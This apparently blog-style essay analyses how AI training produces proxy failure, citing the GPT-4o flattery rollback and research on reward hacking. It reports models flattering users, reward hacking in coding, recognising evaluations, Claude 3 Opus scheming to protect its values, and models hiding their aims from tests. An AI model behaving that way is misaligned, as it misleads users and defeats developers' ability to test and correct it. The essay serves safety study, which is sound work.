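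OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change in weights can be enough to reverse the direction of training. Suppose that a little more flattery lowers the main score by 1 and raises the thumbs score by 3. If the thumbs score has 10% of the weight, the total changes by −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6, and training reduces flattery. At 30% of the weight, the total changes by −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2, and training increases it. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

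OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the new model, which was a round of selection. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the selection relied on some of the same information as the training. If people give higher ratings to a model that flatters them, a trial based on ratings will favour that model too.

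Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though none explicitly reported flattery. The company released the model anyway because of the positive results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

This could happen without anyone gaming the ratings, since users could rate answers honestly and OpenAI did not want a flattering model. But the case is weaker evidence about causes than the multiplication experiments. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

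The update reached all users on April 25. By April 27 the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

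## Which institutional process most resembles gradient-based training?

Gradient descent can produce a flattering model, such as one version of GPT-4o, without the understanding or motives of a person who flatters. An employee who tells the boss what she wants to hear knows who decides on promotions, wants one, and has worked out that praise helps. A teacher who drills a class on old exam questions also understands the test and wants better results. Gradient descent raises the score even when it starts from a network that has random parameters and so contains no knowledge of any kind.

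The honest labs in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation don't know what they are being selected for either, and their methods still get worse. This is the best argument for comparing training to selection without intent, rather than to teachers or employees who cheat. It also suggests that reward hacking doesn't require intent, so developers would have to worry about it even if they were sure that a model had no wish to deceive them.

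However, other processes can do without intent too. People form habits without noticing, and a hen doesn't know that anyone is counting her eggs.

### One account for incentives and selection

John and colleagues treat all these cases as a single phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. In their scheme, a "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a market or a population of peahens, and an agent can be a person, an embryo or a pattern of connections in the brain. Pressure toward failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that are at least partly independent of the goal.

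John and colleagues open with an example of deliberate gaming. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some residents began to farm rats. But the same two conditions hold for newborn marsupials, which do not plan. Some mothers bear more young than they have teats, and one observer saw 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. Speed in reaching a teat is a proxy for an infant's quality. Natural selection has given the young exceptionally strong forearms, which John and colleagues regard as an overinvestment in winning this race.

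Several commentaries published with the article object to this breadth. Moldoveanu argues that proxies fail because agents understand the task better than their regulators do. Bartlett objects to equating a person's intentional choice of actions with the unintentional selection of traits. Pernu would replace the talk of goals and agents with the language of control engineering. John and colleagues reply that agents need no sophistication, and that passive selection may often describe even social and economic cases more accurately. They claim only that intentional choice and unintentional selection are functionally equivalent, which is enough to explain why both can fail.

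A mathematical result supports this modest claim. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features of the world, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on that feature could have raised the proxy further.

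In one example, total value is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), neither can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose both start at 3, for a total of 6. Maximizing happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so the total falls to about 4.25. If both had started at 2, the process would have ended in the same place, but the total would have risen from 4 to about 4.25.

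The proof does not depend on how the process reaches the maximum. Labs, cheating employees, a breeder and gradient descent would all end at the same point if they reached the maximum. So the fact that two processes fail in a similar way is poor evidence that they work alike. To choose an analogue for training, we have to compare how each process moves toward the maximum, which also determines what could stop it.

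### Four candidates

| | Agentless selection | Deliberate gaming | Habit formed by reward | Selective breeding | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does whatever is being shaped know the proxy? | It need not | Yes | It need not | No | It need not, but a capable model may |
| Where does variation come from? | Differences between labs, and imperfect copying | Ideas for raising the score | A person's own varied behaviour | Mutation and new combinations of genes | Sampled answers in reinforcement learning; pretraining takes the right answer from the text |
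| Where does the change occur? | Between units | Within units | Within units | Between units | Within one network |
| What gets the credit for a good score? | The whole lab | Whatever the person thinks caused it | Whatever came just before the reward | The whole animal, with help from relatives' records | Each parameter, though often based on one reward per answer |
| Who can revise the score? | Usually no single body | The institution | Whoever controls the reward | The breeder | The developer |

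Agentless selection matches training on the first row but does worse on the others. The most obvious difference is that training changes a network, whereas the simulated labs never change. (Treating each response as a unit makes reinforcement learning look more like selection, but an institution has no close equivalent of a population of possible responses.)

Selection among labs also assigns credit much less precisely than training does. A successful lab passes on all its habits, including those that had nothing to do with its success. In a field of 100 labs, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.1 between an irrelevant habit and success. With a million independently scored answers, the figure is about 0.001, so training is less likely to spread a useless habit by accident. Still, when a long answer receives a single reward, training credits everything in it. If a bad step always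 appears with a good one, more samples won't distinguish their effects.

Some participants in online debates about AI risk prefer to compare training to selective breeding rather than natural selection. A breeder chooses both the score and the conditions, as a developer does, whereas nobody decides what natural selection favours. The comparison is also fairly reassuring, because people bred dogs to live with them and most dogs rarely attack anyone. Dairy breeders who had neglected fertility were also able to add it to their index.

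This argument is right about who controls the score, but breeding is a poor analogy for how training changes a model because a breeder can't alter an animal that already exists.

Habit is closer in this respect, and John and colleagues show how it can go wrong without intent. They describe dopamine, a signalling chemical, as one of the brain's proxies for value. A burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward helps strengthen the connections that led to the reward. Many addictive drugs interfere with this signal, so the brain overvalues the drug and anything associated with it. The patterns of connections competing for influence can't game the system, and the person need not intend to fool their own brain.

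The brain's reward system is largely inherited, though, while a developer can rewrite a training score overnight. The closest institutional process is therefore probably a habit that forms under a score set by someone else. John and colleagues imagine sales staff who deliberately keep calls short because their department counts calls, even though longer ones would sell more. Suppose instead that one salesperson never thinks about the count, but her supervisor praises her on days when it is high. Over several months her calls get shorter. Nobody has replaced her, she may not know why she has changed, and her supervisor could start praising something else. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, but it assigns credit more precisely and uses many more trials.

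Pretraining fits this picture less well because it is closer to copying a teacher. Breeding is a better analogy for a later stage, when developers compare several trained models and build on the best one.

In institutions, these processes often occur together. *Understanding Proxy Failure* simulates a social network in which a few "pioneers" discover a shortcut and others may adopt it. The shortcut spread faster and lasted longer when the pioneers were well connected. A pioneer may be gaming while the people who copy the shortcut regard it as normal practice. In training, shared parameters could similarly carry a trick learned on one task over to others.

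### When the model recognises the test

Current models can sometimes recognise a test and reason about how to pass it, so training may produce a system that games its score even though training itself requires no intent. The comparison so far leaves out this possibility because it treats a model as passively shaped by training.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe training as selecting among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence what it does. For example, a simple pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. If reaching for rubbish earns a reward, training strengthens that pattern. In general, patterns gain influence when they lead to behaviour that causes training to strengthen them.

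One possible pattern is to predict which action will score best and then take it. This works on any task where the predictions are accurate, so it covers more tasks than a narrow trick does. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect varied training to favour general patterns, although a set of narrow ones may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

They describe three types of motivation that could all earn the maximum reward in a simplified model of training. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward itself, or something closely tied to keeping its influence. A "schemer" has some other long-term goal and scores well so that developers will keep using it. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing graders. All three might give the same answers in training but behave differently afterwards. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection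 model*, argues that a capable reward-seeker would have reason to find creative ways to get what it wants, while a kludge tuned to its training tasks probably would not.

What shaped a behaviour is therefore a separate question from how it works. The follow-up post gives the example of wanting children. Natural selection has no intentions, but it helped create this desire, and people who have it make deliberate plans. Similarly, a model produced by an agentless process can still game a test. Deliberate selection can also produce traits that involve no planning by the animal, as when breeders selected broiler chickens for weight.

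There is some evidence that models behave differently depending on the situation. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that Anthropic researchers studied a model that pursued reward hacks when programming but behaved well in conversation. Good behaviour in one setting is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another. They also say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have become somewhat better at recognising evaluations because its training resembled them.

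These findings don't show that either model wanted a high score. A driver may slow down at a speed camera out of habit, without thinking about the fine, and a model could similarly have learned to behave differently whenever a task looks like a test. The clearest case of strategic behaviour that Mallen and Shlegeris mention is Claude 3 Opus, an older model that schemed in certain situations to protect values it already had, such as concern for animal welfare, though it rarely did so overall.

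A model might also cheat because it has misunderstood what people want. Suppose it gets more reward by writing a faulty test's expected answer directly into a program. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that training might then teach it to believe that its developers want this, in which case telling it otherwise could change its behaviour.

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeking model should accept. A model that mainly seeks to keep its influence should decline, because it would expect developers to train the behaviour away. The test can therefore expose gaming for reward but miss gaming for influence.

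Developers' own tests can have the same weakness. Suppose that 70 of 100 candidate models behave as intended, 25 chase reward openly and 5 hide their aims. A test rejects 80% of the open reward-chasers, 20% of the models that hide their aims and none of the good ones. The share of bad models falls from 30% to 11%, so the test is worth using. But models that hide their aims now make up 44% of the bad ones, up from 17%, even though the developers were trying to select against concealment.

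Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. According to the follow-up post, the theory also leaves out reflection, which may be the main influence on what AI systems want. The theory is therefore more useful for listing what training could produce than for estimating how likely each result is.

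### Which remedies carry over

An analogy is useful if it correctly predicts what will fix the problem. The four candidates make quite different predictions.

| Remedy | Agentless selection | Deliberate gaming | Habit formed by reward | Selective breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the score | Works slowly, through turnover | Works quickly, until people find a way around the new score | Works as new rewards build new habits | Works over several generations |
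| Punish offenders | Works only if it changes who trains the next generation | Works if the expected penalty exceeds the gain | Works if the penalty reliably follows the behaviour | Works only by keeping animals from breeding |
| Appeal to norms | Does little unless norms affect hiring | Can work | Can help people resist a habit they have noticed | Does nothing |
| Allocate rewards at random | Weakens the trend without reversing it | Removes the reason to game, but also the reward for good work | May strengthen arbitrary habits | Stops the trend without reversing it |

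Changing the score is easier in training than in most institutions. According to John and colleagues, Princeton University tried to curb grade inflation but gave up after no other university followed and students began to rank it lower. A developer can change a model's reward without anyone else's agreement, although competition for users may discourage it. No one can bring back careful labs that closed decades ago, but a developer can restore a saved copy of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

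A new score usually has its own weaknesses. John and colleagues call the resulting cycle of exploits and corrections a "proxy treadmill". If a model never produces the better answers that the new score would reward, developers also have to supply examples of them.

Punishment works differently in training than among the simulated labs. Suppose that a shortcut gains 10 points, but one user in five, chosen at random, is caught and loses 100. The shortcut loses 10 points on average, so a calculating employee would avoid it. It could still spread among the simulated labs, because the four in five that escape have the highest scores. Gradient ascent on expected reward follows the average, so it would make the shortcut rarer. In this respect training resembles deterrence, even if the model has no information about the penalty.

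The result changes if detection isn't random. If a checker always catches a blatant version of the shortcut but never a subtle one, training removes the blatant version and keeps rewarding the subtle one. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a luckier outcome, in which early penalties discourage a model from trying that kind of shortcut, so it never discovers the subtle version. Developers who saw only that the blatant version had disappeared could not tell which outcome had occurred.

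Appeals to norms can work better when people game a measure deliberately than when selection alone makes it fail. Hens cannot respond to such appeals, and decades of warnings about small samples did little to improve psychology. In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues cite an experiment in which gaming disappeared once the instructions were clear and procedurally fair. They recommend relying on people's motivation where it already supports the goal, since doctors generally want to help patients and scientists want to do good research. Incentives can weaken that motivation by implying distrust.

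Unusually, language models can understand an appeal even if nobody thinks they have a profession to honour. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that pretraining on human writing gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness at an early stage, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motivations. Natural selection has no such stage. A commenter on the Mallen and Shlegeris post argues that training models on written descriptions of how they should behave, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, is more promising than relying on abstract reward.

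A model can understand a norm without following it. If ignoring an instruction earns more reward, training will tend to weaken the instruction's influence. Adding norms is therefore useful, but the score still needs to be sound.

Random allocation carries over badly to model training. In the three-lab example, distributing half of the field's growth at random would halve the selection term, from 0.025 to 0.0125. Giving a model random rewards would remove the pressure to cheat, but also any pressure to improve, leaving only random changes. Random inspection makes more sense. Suppose a shortcut earns one point, but developers carefully check a random 5% of answers and deduct 30 points whenever they find the shortcut. If the check always recognises it, the average reward for using the shortcut is 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.5. A check can therefore influence training even if it is too expensive to use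 more than occasionally.

Keeping the score secret is another remedy that depends on the analogy. In another commentary, Haig suggests that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work. Secrecy can protect a score from people who need to know the rules to exploit them, but it doesn't protect the score in training, because every update moves the parameters toward a higher score whether or not anyone has described that score to the model. A secret test remains informative only if developers don't train on it or repeatedly use it to choose models.

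Economists recommend weaker incentives when a measure captures the goal poorly. John and colleagues say this is why so many firms pay fixed wages instead of rewarding measured performance. The equivalent in training is to stop earlier or penalize large changes to the model. This limits how far an error can grow, but it can also preserve errors that further training would have removed, as it did in the multiplication experiments.

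Unlike employers, developers can also examine the computations inside a model. Mallen and Shlegeris think these would be harder for a model to fake than its behaviour, because it can't deliberately control them at a low level. But they warn that the methods may not be reliable enough to train against. Even without any intent to deceive, training could change the internal signals that developers measure and leave the unwanted behaviour in place.
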